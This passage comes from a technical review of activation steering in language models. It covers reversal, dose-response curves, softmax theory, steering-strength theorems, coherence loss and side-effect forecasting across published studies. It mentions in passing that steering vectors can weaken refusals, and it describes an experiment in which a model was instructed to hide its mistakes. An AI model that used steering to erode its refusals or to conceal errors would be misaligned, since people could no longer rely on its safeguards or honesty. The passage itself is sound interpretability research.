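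Removing the answer letters from the test therefore did not guarantee that steering would work in the intended direction, even on average. The vectors still came from two-option questions, so a fault learned from that format could have carried over. Raj also did not check the judge against human ratings, and the small change in refusal is weak evidence on its own.

Gadgil and colleagues avoid the letters in both training and testing. They used pairs of complete answers to the same question, one true and one false, or one safer and one less safe. To the question of why veins look blue, one answer says that blue light does not penetrate far into tissue and the other that blood without oxygen is blue. Instead of comparing two letters, they added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and subtracted the total for the undesired answer from the total for the desired one. They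 then fitted a slope over steering strengths, as before. The table gives the share of prompts on which that slope was zero or negative, using one fixed layer for each behaviour:

| Model | Two-option questions | Full answers, truthfulness | Full answers, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 17% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 48% | 47% |

Reversal still occurs when the model gives full answers instead of letters, but the columns cover different behaviours, so they cannot show whether full answers make it more common. The 52% for safety in Llama 2 is weaker evidence than the result for safety in Qwen 1.5, because the average slope in Llama 2 was close to zero (−0.05), and a vector with no systematic effect would go the wrong way about half the time. In Qwen 1.5, a third of the prompts did not respond as intended even though the average slope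 was strongly positive (5.04).

This is good evidence that answer letters don't cause every reversal, although they clearly cause some. A bias towards "Yes" could also persist in ordinary conversation, where users' questions often invite agreement or disagreement.

Gadgil and colleagues measure how likely the model is to produce two prewritten answers, rather than what it writes freely. Steering could make one safe answer less likely while making other safe answers more likely, which would register as a reversal on this measure. Braun describes steering in open-ended text as understudied and calls for measures that go beyond logit differences. Researchers would need to judge several sampled answers to each prompt, with and without the vector, to find the rate of reversal in text that users would see.

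## How the effect depends on steering strength

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 3 may make one vector start working and another stop. A dose-response curve plots the outcome over the whole range of strengths. Every prompt has its own curve, but papers usually report the average over many prompts.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists describe such curves in terms of potency and efficacy. A drug is more potent if less of it is needed to produce an effect of a given size. Its efficacy is the largest effect it can produce. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, a primer for eye doctors, warns that people often confuse the two. A drug that reaches half its maximum effect at a low concentration is potent, but a less potent drug may have a larger effect at a high enough concentration.

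A standard formula for the curve is the Hill equation, which *Quantification of receptor binding from response data obtained at different receptor levels* gives for drugs. For steering it becomes

E(α) = Eₘₐₓ × αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ)

Here E(α) is the effect at strength α, Eₘₐₓ is the efficacy, and n sets how steeply the curve rises. The half-effect strength, α₅₀, is the strength at which the effect reaches half its fitted maximum. Pharmacologists call it the EC50, and a lower value means higher potency.

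A test at a single strength cannot separate potency from efficacy. Suppose one vector has a maximum effect of 4 logits and a half-effect strength of 1 on prompt P, and a maximum of 8 and a half-effect strength of 3 on prompt Q. With n = 1, the effects are:

| Strength α | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

At α = 1 the prompts look identical. At weaker settings P looks easier to steer, and at stronger ones Q does.

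In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models both in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents, and divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. In all five comparisons suitable for scoring, the ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so the same data could support the claim that steering affects agents less than chat or more, depending on the strength chosen.

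Half-effect strengths are comparable only if the vectors are on the same scale, and papers scale them differently. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) divides each vector by its length, so α is the distance moved. The same distance can still be a large change in a model with small activations and a negligible one in a model with large activations. In Pinto's chat experiments, the half-effect strength was 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. Dividing by the typical length of each model's activations reduced the spread across models from 479-fold to 22-fold, which is still too wide to treat the rescaled strength as a common unit.

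Some curves have no usable half-effect strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers with features from sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into more interpretable directions) and looks for the strength at which each feature's effect crosses a threshold. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features did not cross it within the range tested. These features are best treated as censored, meaning that the strength they need lies somewhere above the strongest setting tested, because dropping them would make the model look easier to steer than it is.

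A fitting program can also misplace the midpoint of a curve that rises and then falls. In one of Pinto's agent experiments, on OLMo-2-7B, the response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after the text had broken down. The program put the midpoint at 37, where the response was falling, and Pinto excluded the result.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

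The Hill curve only rises as steering strength increases, but a token's probability can rise and then fall even if steering doesn't damage the model. The probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so an increase for some tokens must lower the probability of others.

Suppose that each token's logit is a straight line in α, with slope mₖ for token k. The softmax then gives

pₖ(α) = pₖ(0) exp(mₖα) / Σⱼ pⱼ(0) exp(mⱼα)

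Steering multiplies each starting probability by exp(mₖα), and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Differentiating gives

dpₖ/dα = pₖ (mₖ − m̄), where m̄ = Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ

The term m̄ is the mean slope, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability while its slope is above this mean and loses probability once its slope is below it. The mean itself changes with α:

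dm̄/dα = Σⱼ pⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)²

As steering gets stronger, probability keeps moving to the tokens with steep slopes, so the mean slope rises. Its rate of change equals the variance of the slopes, which is never negative. Eventually the mean exceeds the slope of every token except the steepest.

Take an invented vector for joy and three possible next words: "ecstatic" with a slope of 2, "pleased" with a slope of 1 and "fine" with a slope of 0. One prompt asks how somebody felt at the dentist, and another how they felt at a wedding. The probabilities, in the order ecstatic, pleased, fine, are:

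| Strength α | Dentist | Wedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.72 | 0.29, 0.41, 0.29 |
| 1.39 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.84, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.91, 0.09, 0.00 |

"Pleased" peaks when the mean slope reaches 1, which happens when "ecstatic" and "fine" are equally likely. That gives a peak at

α = ½ ln(p_fine / p_ecstatic)

using the starting probabilities. The result is ½ ln 16 = 1.39 for the dentist and ½ ln 2 = 0.35 for the wedding. The vector and its slopes are the same in both cases, but the best strength for "pleased" is four times as large on one prompt as on the other.

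The probability of "pleased" returns to its starting value at a strength of 2.77 on the dentist prompt and 0.69 on the wedding prompt, in each case twice the strength at which it peaks. At any strength between 0.69 and 2.77, steering makes "pleased" more likely on the dentist prompt and less likely on the wedding prompt. A researcher who measured this probability would record a success and a reversal, although the prompts differ only in where they started.

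This cannot explain the anti-steerable prompts that Tan and colleagues found by measuring logit differences. If the slopes are fixed, as in the earlier toy model, steering changes a logit difference by the same amount on every prompt. Steering can lower the difference on some prompts and raise it on others only if the slopes vary between prompts.

### Theorems for a simplified model

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved results of this kind for difference-of-means vectors. Their paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The main theorems rest on strong assumptions:

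- The vocabulary divides into equal groups with no overlap, and each group is a concept.
- Each context in the training data contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability after a context depends only on whether the two share a concept, and is higher if they do.
- The model has one freely adjustable list of numbers per context and a single matrix that turns the list into logits.
- The model has learned the training probabilities exactly.

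Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. The assumptions give each token z a slope with a simple meaning:

M(z) = mean log-probability of z over the positive contexts − mean log-probability of z over the negative contexts

The slope is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Each token's slope is the same for every prompt because there are no non-linear layers between the vector and the logits.

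It follows from the derivation above that, as the steering strength α increases, the probability of every token whose slope is neither the largest nor the smallest rises to a single peak and then falls. On any one prompt, tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so over some range of strengths the off-target tokens become less likely while the target tokens become more likely. At very large α, all the probability goes to the tokens with the largest slope. The strengths at which tokens peak also depend on the context, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that the strength should be chosen for each prompt.

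The total probability of the target concept behaves differently from that of its individual tokens. It follows an S-shaped curve:

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r − ν(α)))

Here r is the concept's log-odds without steering, and ν(α) grows at a rate equal to the mean slope inside the concept minus the mean slope outside it. This difference is always positive for the target concept, so the concept's total probability always rises. If "ecstatic" and "pleased" make up the target concept, their combined probability on the dentist prompt rises from 0.20 to 0.97 at α = 3, even though the probability of "pleased" ends below its starting value.

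If a concept includes neither the tokens with the highest slopes nor those with the lowest, its probability falls to zero under very strong steering in either direction. The paper's prose describes a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero. If every token in a concept has a slope at or below that of every token outside it, the concept's probability falls across the whole range of steering strengths.

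Under these assumptions, steering can never make the target concept less likely on any prompt. If it does so on a real prompt, at least one of the assumptions must be false, most likely the assumption that there are no non-linear layers.

Another theorem concerns cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For small α, steering increases it on the training data by approximately

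½ α² × (average variance of M over next tokens)

Halving the strength therefore cuts this penalty to a quarter. The penalty also depends on the prompt. At α = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.04 for the dentist prompt and 0.07 for the wedding prompt. The wedding value is higher because that prompt starts with its probability spread over more varied slopes.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows if the model already predicts its data perfectly, because any change must then make its predictions worse. But weak steering in the right direction could improve a model that still makes errors, or one used on text unlike its training data.

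Their last result covers ordinary transformers, with attention, feed-forward steps and normalisation. As α grows without limit, the logits approach

LN(v) Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalisation and W is the output matrix. The prompt does not appear in this expression. Later layers normalise their input, so what they add stays bounded while αv keeps growing, and eventually the vector swamps everything else. At negative strengths the same happens with −v.

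On lettered questions, extreme steering makes the model prefer the same letter every time, regardless of which letter marks the target answer. This happens even if the vector steers the model by the meaning of the answers at moderate strengths.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The team built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. In the main tests, they added each vector to every position of the prompt at a middle layer.

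As the steering strength α increased, the probabilities of most of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200 rose to a peak and then declined, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the expected U shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

The results for concept probability were less tidy. At each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each one contained the concept. They describe the predicted S shape as "more often true than false". The curves were messier for lying than for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. One curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Stricter instructions removed most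 of that rise.

These tests support the general shapes but provide little evidence on differences between prompts. The token curves come from one context at a time, and the concept curves are averages over the 12 prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not measure how far the peaks move from one prompt to another, although that prediction matters most for choosing a strength.

### How far the linear assumption holds

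The derivation and the token theorem both assume that logits are linear in α. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related assumption in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It measured the difference in log-probability between two complete answers to the same question, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. This difference grew roughly linearly at small steering strengths, but departed from linearity at larger ones and eventually levelled off.

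Xu and colleagues think that strong steering pushes activations out of the region the model learned to handle in training, so the later layers decode them less reliably. They fitted a formula based on this idea, and for difference-of-means vectors it explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the measured curves. But the formula has up to nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the explanation.

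*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats steering as a constant shift in the log-odds of a behaviour. Examples in the prompt shift the same log-odds, so they can partly substitute for a stronger vector. Over the range of steering strengths where the effect kept rising, Bigelow and colleagues found that the behaviour's probability followed the S-shaped curve this account predicts.

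On this account, prompts can differ in both potency and efficacy even when the vector shifts their log-odds by the same amount. Suppose that steering adds α to the log-odds of the behaviour on every prompt. On a prompt where the log-odds start at −3, the model has a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, so steering can add at most 95 percentage points. It adds half of that at α = 3.1. On a prompt where they start at −0.5, the chance is 38%, so steering can add at most 62 points, and it adds half of that at α = 1.3. Part of the variation in half-effect strength may therefore reflect how inclined the model already was to show the behaviour. Measuring logit differences at several strengths would separate the effect of the starting point from real differences in how steeply the log-odds rise with steering strength.

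### Success rates in the ASTEER dataset

The labels under-steered, successful and over-steered come from ASTEER, a dataset that Fan and colleagues published in June 2026. It pairs each of 150 target concepts with the same 50 prompts, drawn at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Fifty concepts concern surface form, such as using emojis, answering in Korean or giving exactly three bullet points. Another fifty concern tone and structure, such as asking a clarifying question. The rest concern personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering like a lawyer or mentioning physics.

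Fan and colleagues steered three small models with two kinds of vector, each built from 50 synthetic texts that show the concept and 50 that do not. One kind is the usual difference of means, which they tried at 45 strengths. The other, which they call Probe, consists of the weights of a linear classifier that learned to tell the two sets of activations apart, and they tried it at 18 strengths. These combinations make up the 1.4 million answers. The table gives the percentage labelled successful:

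| Model | Vector | All concepts | Surface form | Tone and structure | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
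| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

The overall success rates of 11% to 23% appear to pool every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they probably understate the chance of success at a well-chosen strength. Testing a wider range of strengths would have lowered them. Because the rates depend on which strengths were tested, the table is also a poor guide to which kind of vector works better. On Qwen and Gemma, Probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as differences of means did, so the two sets of strengths are not equivalent.

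When Fan and colleagues combined all concepts and prompts, success was also low at each strength. That can happen even if every combination of concept and prompt is steerable, because different combinations may need different strengths. If each one succeeded over a fifth of the range, and these successful strengths were spread evenly across it, the success rate would be about 20% at every strength, even though each combination would always succeed at the right strength for it.

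Surface form was the hardest category for all three models. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture such features less well than more abstract ones. Some of these features also require an exact amount. For example, a vector may make bullet points more likely, but increasing its strength will not make the model stop at three.

As steering strength increased, under-steered answers became steadily rarer and over-steered answers steadily more common, while success rose and then fell. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a similar curve for personality and persona traits. Their expression peaked at low to moderate strengths, though a minority of traits, mostly related to formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

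The rise and fall in ASTEER's success rate is consistent with the S-shaped curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, because the two studies judged outputs by different standards. Taimeskhanov and colleagues counted any output containing a word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. In ASTEER, an output also had to answer the prompt coherently, so the success rate can fall while the concept is still becoming more common.

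### Differences between concepts and between prompts

The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts, which went quickly from under-steered to over-steered, and wide for others, which changed gradually. The range also varied between prompts, though Fan and colleagues say it varied less. This seems hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' finding that, within some datasets, steering helps on about half the prompts and has the opposite effect on the rest.

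The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Fan and colleagues compare prompts by plotting each prompt's results over all the concepts together, which can hide large differences within a single concept. Suppose that steering towards humour works on prompts 1 to 25 and fails on prompts 26 to 50, and that steering towards formality does the opposite. Steering then works for one of the two concepts on every prompt, so the prompts look identical, even though success on either concept depends entirely on the prompt. Tan and colleagues looked at each behaviour separately, which makes such differences visible.

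Measuring steering strength by α probably exaggerates how much the usable range differs between concepts. Fan and colleagues multiplied each raw vector by α, and the vectors' lengths vary by concept, so the same α moves the activations further for some concepts than for others. Part of the variation in the usable range would disappear if all vectors had the same length, but how much is unknown.

ASTEER also measures different outcomes from Tan and colleagues. It labels an answer without the target concept as under-steered whether the vector did nothing or pushed the model the wrong way, so it cannot show reversal. Its instructions are open-ended, so they lack the answer letters that caused some of the variation Tan and colleagues found.

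ASTEER provides some evidence that the best strength depends on the prompt even within a concept. Fan and colleagues used the dataset to train SteerBoost, a predictor that ranks strengths for each prompt. Trying strengths in that order produced more successes than using the one strength that had worked best for the concept in training. But the SteerBoost search allowed up to 20 tries per prompt, stopping at the first success, while the fixed strength had a single try. More tries produce more successes even when strength makes no difference. If every answer had an independent 5% chance of success, a search over 45 strengths would find at least one success on 90% of prompts. Generating new answers at each prompt's apparent best strength would show how much of the advantage comes from matching the strength to the prompt.

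A smooth average curve can hide abrupt changes in individual answers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks for the strength at which answers average 30 out of 100 for each sparse-autoencoder feature it tests. The answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, and the strength required varied widely between features. Pharmacologists distinguish the dose that produces half the maximum effect in one patient from the dose at which half of all patients respond. Similarly, an average steering curve can seem to show each answer changing gradually when it mostly shows a growing share of answers derailing.

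If prompts need different steering strengths, a single setting may not work for all of them. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves this for a simple model of steering in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. In this model, each example has a minimum strength at which the target behaviour becomes likely enough. If the highest of these minimums exceeds the largest strength that keeps every answer coherent, no constant strength can succeed on all examples. As the strength is raised to steer the most resistant examples, those already leaning towards the behaviour lose coherence first.

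## Loss of coherence and other damage

Strong steering damages a model's answers, which is why success rises and then falls as the strength increases. The damage takes several forms, which can occur separately.

### What coherence means

An answer is fluent if its sentences are grammatical and read naturally, coherent if its ideas connect and serve a clear purpose, relevant if it addresses the prompt, and accurate if what it says is true. Suppose somebody asks how many legs a spider has, and over-steering towards joy produces this answer: "Eight! Eight happy legs, happy happy legs, so happy joy legs joy joy." The answer is relevant and accurate, but it is not coherent, and it stops being fluent after a few words. A well-written explanation that spiders have six legs because they are insects would be fluent, coherent and relevant, but inaccurate.

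Researchers define coherence differently. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from random or off-task text to a clear, well-organised answer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), a judge model combines fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance into one score from 0 to 100. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores fluency and relevance separately. A fluent answer on the wrong topic would lose points for coherence in the first two studies but keep full marks for fluency in the third. The definition also matters because some researchers discard incoherent answers before measuring behaviour, which can bias the result.

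### Why strong steering breaks text

The usual explanation, which Xu and colleagues share, is that strong steering pushes activations outside the range that occurs in training. The most direct evidence comes from moving the activations back toward that range. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a second model, trained on the ordinary activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that makes steered activations look more natural. This improved the trade-off between fluency and the target concept across steering strengths, so it did more than weaken the steering. Xu and colleagues again offer only a close fit as evidence. Their decay curve typically explained more than 97% of the variation in task performance.

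Normalisation offers a related explanation. Because later layers rescale each activation to a standard length, a large vector crowds out what came from the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for extreme strengths. Take an activation of length r and add a steering vector of length α at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps this fraction of its former size:

r / √(r² + α²)

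The fraction is 71% when the vector is as long as the activation, 32% when it is three times as long and 10% when it is ten times as long. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* reports that steering often needed vectors at least as long as the activations.

But normalisation does not fully explain the damage at the strengths people use. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated an activation's direction from its length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For ordinary steering, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They then rotated every activation to the same angle from the steering vector and varied only its length. At the strongest setting, making activations 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) by a factor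 of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Greater length makes the updates from later layers relatively smaller, so if this swamping were the only problem, the greater length should have made the text slightly worse. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest, but did not test, that a longer activation has more room for information unrelated to the steered concept. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combined two safeguards, one that restored the activation's length and one that limited how far it lay along the steering vector. Together they improved fluency without weakening the behavioural effect. Given Aparin and Gaintseva's result, the limit probably helped more than the restored length.

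Steering can also disturb attention. A model computes attention scores by comparing a token's query with earlier tokens' keys. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) changed the queries. When the change was orthogonal to keys, which leaves the attention scores for those keys the same, steering in Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of its effect and general performance fell by less than 10%.

Finally, errors may build up because the model reads its own steered text as it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* supports this by showing that earlier text changes the effect of the same vector. When Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards irrelevant topics, its continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance if it started from nothing, and 30.4 if it continued an on-topic opening it had written without steering. But steering can do damage without this build-up. Aparin and Gaintseva found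 that strong steering sharply raised perplexity on Wikipedia passages, where the model had none of its own text to read.

### Coherence and accuracy in Llama 8B and 70B

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several sparse-autoencoder features. They used 14 such requests and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of 9,576 answers per model.

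| Condition | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 4.6 | 64% | 4.9 | 86% |
| Request in the prompt | 4.6 | 66% | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 2.2 | 46% | 3.9 | 73% |
| Auto Steer and prompt | 2.5 | 53% | 4.4 | 79% |

Across individual answers, coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.302 in the smaller model and 0.307 in the larger one. Accuracy was 70–90% among the most coherent answers and 30–35% among the least coherent, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its wording, which would mean that the same internal damage causes both incoherent text and wrong answers.

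The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. It pools all four conditions, and the unsteered ones are both more coherent and more accurate. Calculating from the averages in the table, these differences between conditions alone contribute 0.09 to 0.16 of the correlation in the 8B model and 0.05 to 0.14 in the 70B model, depending on how much coherence varies within each condition. The rest comes from differences between answers in the same condition, but those have other possible explanations:

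- Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent answers often lacked it. Some of the link is therefore built into the scoring.
- Hard questions may produce both muddled reasoning and wrong answers, even without steering.
- Incoherent reasoning may itself cause the wrong answer, because the model reads that reasoning before choosing.

Asking the steered model to answer immediately would rule out the last explanation. Aparin and Gaintseva ran a similar test, scoring MMLU from the probabilities of the possible answers, with no written reasoning. Accuracy still fell substantially under their strongest length-preserving steering, so steering can damage a model's performance even when the model has no bad reasoning to read. However, their method differs from Auto Steer, and the result does not show how much of the 0.30 has this cause. *Steering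 at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge and fluency did not predict the loss of coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The damage varied greatly between requests. In the 8B model, accuracy fell to 25% when Auto Steer made answers "educational" and to 32% when it made them humorous, but stayed at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers. Requests that suited exam questions generally did less harm. Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default strength, so a weaker setting might have avoided much of the loss.

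### Uniform and selective steering

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token's activations, including those that already show the desired behaviour. Herbster and colleagues compared this uniform method with two that steer only some tokens. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They tested honesty on 112 prompts and compassion on 40.

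Both selective methods calculate the projection ρ, which measures how far a token's activation lies along the steering vector. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies a boundary m, and tokens at or above it stay unchanged. For tokens below it, the target method moves ρ to a fixed value inside or beyond the range for good answers. The mirror method moves it to

ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

At α = 1, this is ρ reflected across the boundary, so tokens farther below the boundary move more.

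| Behaviour | Steering | Behaviour score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | 24 | 94 | 82% |
| Honesty | Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion | None | 25 | 88 | 82% |
| Compassion | Uniform | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82% |

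The similar coherence scores are weak evidence about which method is safer, because Herbster and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength partly to keep coherence high. MMLU is a better test because they did not use it to make those choices. The mirror method did the least damage on MMLU, but it also improved behaviour the least, so some of its advantage may come from steering less. On Qwen3.6-27B, it beat uniform steering on compassion (78 against 71) but did much worse on honesty (54 against 80).

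Steering only selected tokens did not always preserve performance on unrelated tasks. In Llama, the activations for ordinary questions often lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method classified them as dishonest. It then moved them to a point 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers, which explains why Llama's MMLU score fell further than it did with uniform steering.

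The methods differed more in long conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support, coherence declined under uniform steering, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%. It stayed stable with the mirror method. The vector and strength were the same at every turn, so the growing conversation must have made the damage worse. This would be expected if errors build up in the text the model reads.

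### The October 2026 evaluation suite

SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, covers a wider range of damage. It applies 15 measures to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. GPT-4o-mini scores outputs from 0 to 2 on the target concept, fluency and relevance, while standard tests cover knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The more resource-intensive tests use 50 concepts and the others use 500.

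Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of damage into one score. No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than their best prompting method did without also doing more damage. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, the learned method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered general performance by an average of 0.12 on the suite's normalised scale. Learned methods generally had a better trade-off than differences of means. The comparison weights all eleven measures equally, so an operator who cares only about mathematics or refusals might rank the methods differently.

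Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, so they came from the vector's content rather than from small disturbances in general.

### Which prompts lose coherence first

Nobody appears to have ranked individual prompts by the steering strength at which the model's output loses coherence. Sprejer and colleagues report the damage separately for each requested behaviour, and Herbster and colleagues average it over their test prompts.

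Yang and colleagues' comparison of languages comes closest to an answer. They chose one strength for each method on English prompts, then applied it to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model on the 0–2 scales, with English first and the average of the other languages second:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
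|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

With the difference of means, the effect on the target concept was the same in other languages, but the damage more than doubled. Checking only whether the behaviour transferred would miss this. These results are averages, and a lower steering strength might work better in the other languages.

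The normalisation formula suggests that activation length may also be a predictor. The same vector turns a short activation further than a long one, so prompts that produce short activations should be easier to over-steer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, but they did not test whether length predicts which prompts break down.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a small informal experiment, tried to steer Gemma 3 models into giving wrong answers to factual questions. The range of steering strengths that changed the answer without badly hurting performance on simple coding tasks varied by question, and the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. But each question had its own vector, so the differences may come from the vectors rather than the questions. Fan and colleagues' ASTEER dataset would allow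 a better test because it uses the same 50 prompts for every concept and labels when the answers become over-steered.

### Changes in behaviours nobody meant to steer

Steering can change behaviours it doesn't target, even when the text remains readable. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). For each vector, they found the range of strengths that did not make the text degenerate. They then generated 20 answers to each of 96 prompts across that range, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

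Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Much of the change followed one pattern, in which vectors tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser.

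Cosine similarity between steering vectors is commonly used to anticipate side effects, but it predicts them poorly because they are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity has the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects correctly in these pairs. Overall, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal vector could still affect refusals.

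Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from how the model processes ordinary text. They fitted a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, and trained a linear probe rⱼ to recognise each behaviour j in the later activations. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the steering vector. The forecast therefore needs no steered answers, and swapping i and j can change its sign.

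The forecasts are useful but imprecise. For behaviours whose side effects the method had not seen, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.83 to 0.91, so noise explains little of the remaining gap between predicted and measured effects. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. These tests covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

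It was worse at predicting the size of an effect. A behaviour's sensitivity to other steering vectors was a better predictor, but measuring that sensitivity requires steering experiments. The forecasts also describe averages over prompts, so an operator can learn from them that a vector tends to weaken refusals, but not on which requests.

### Correction partway through an answer

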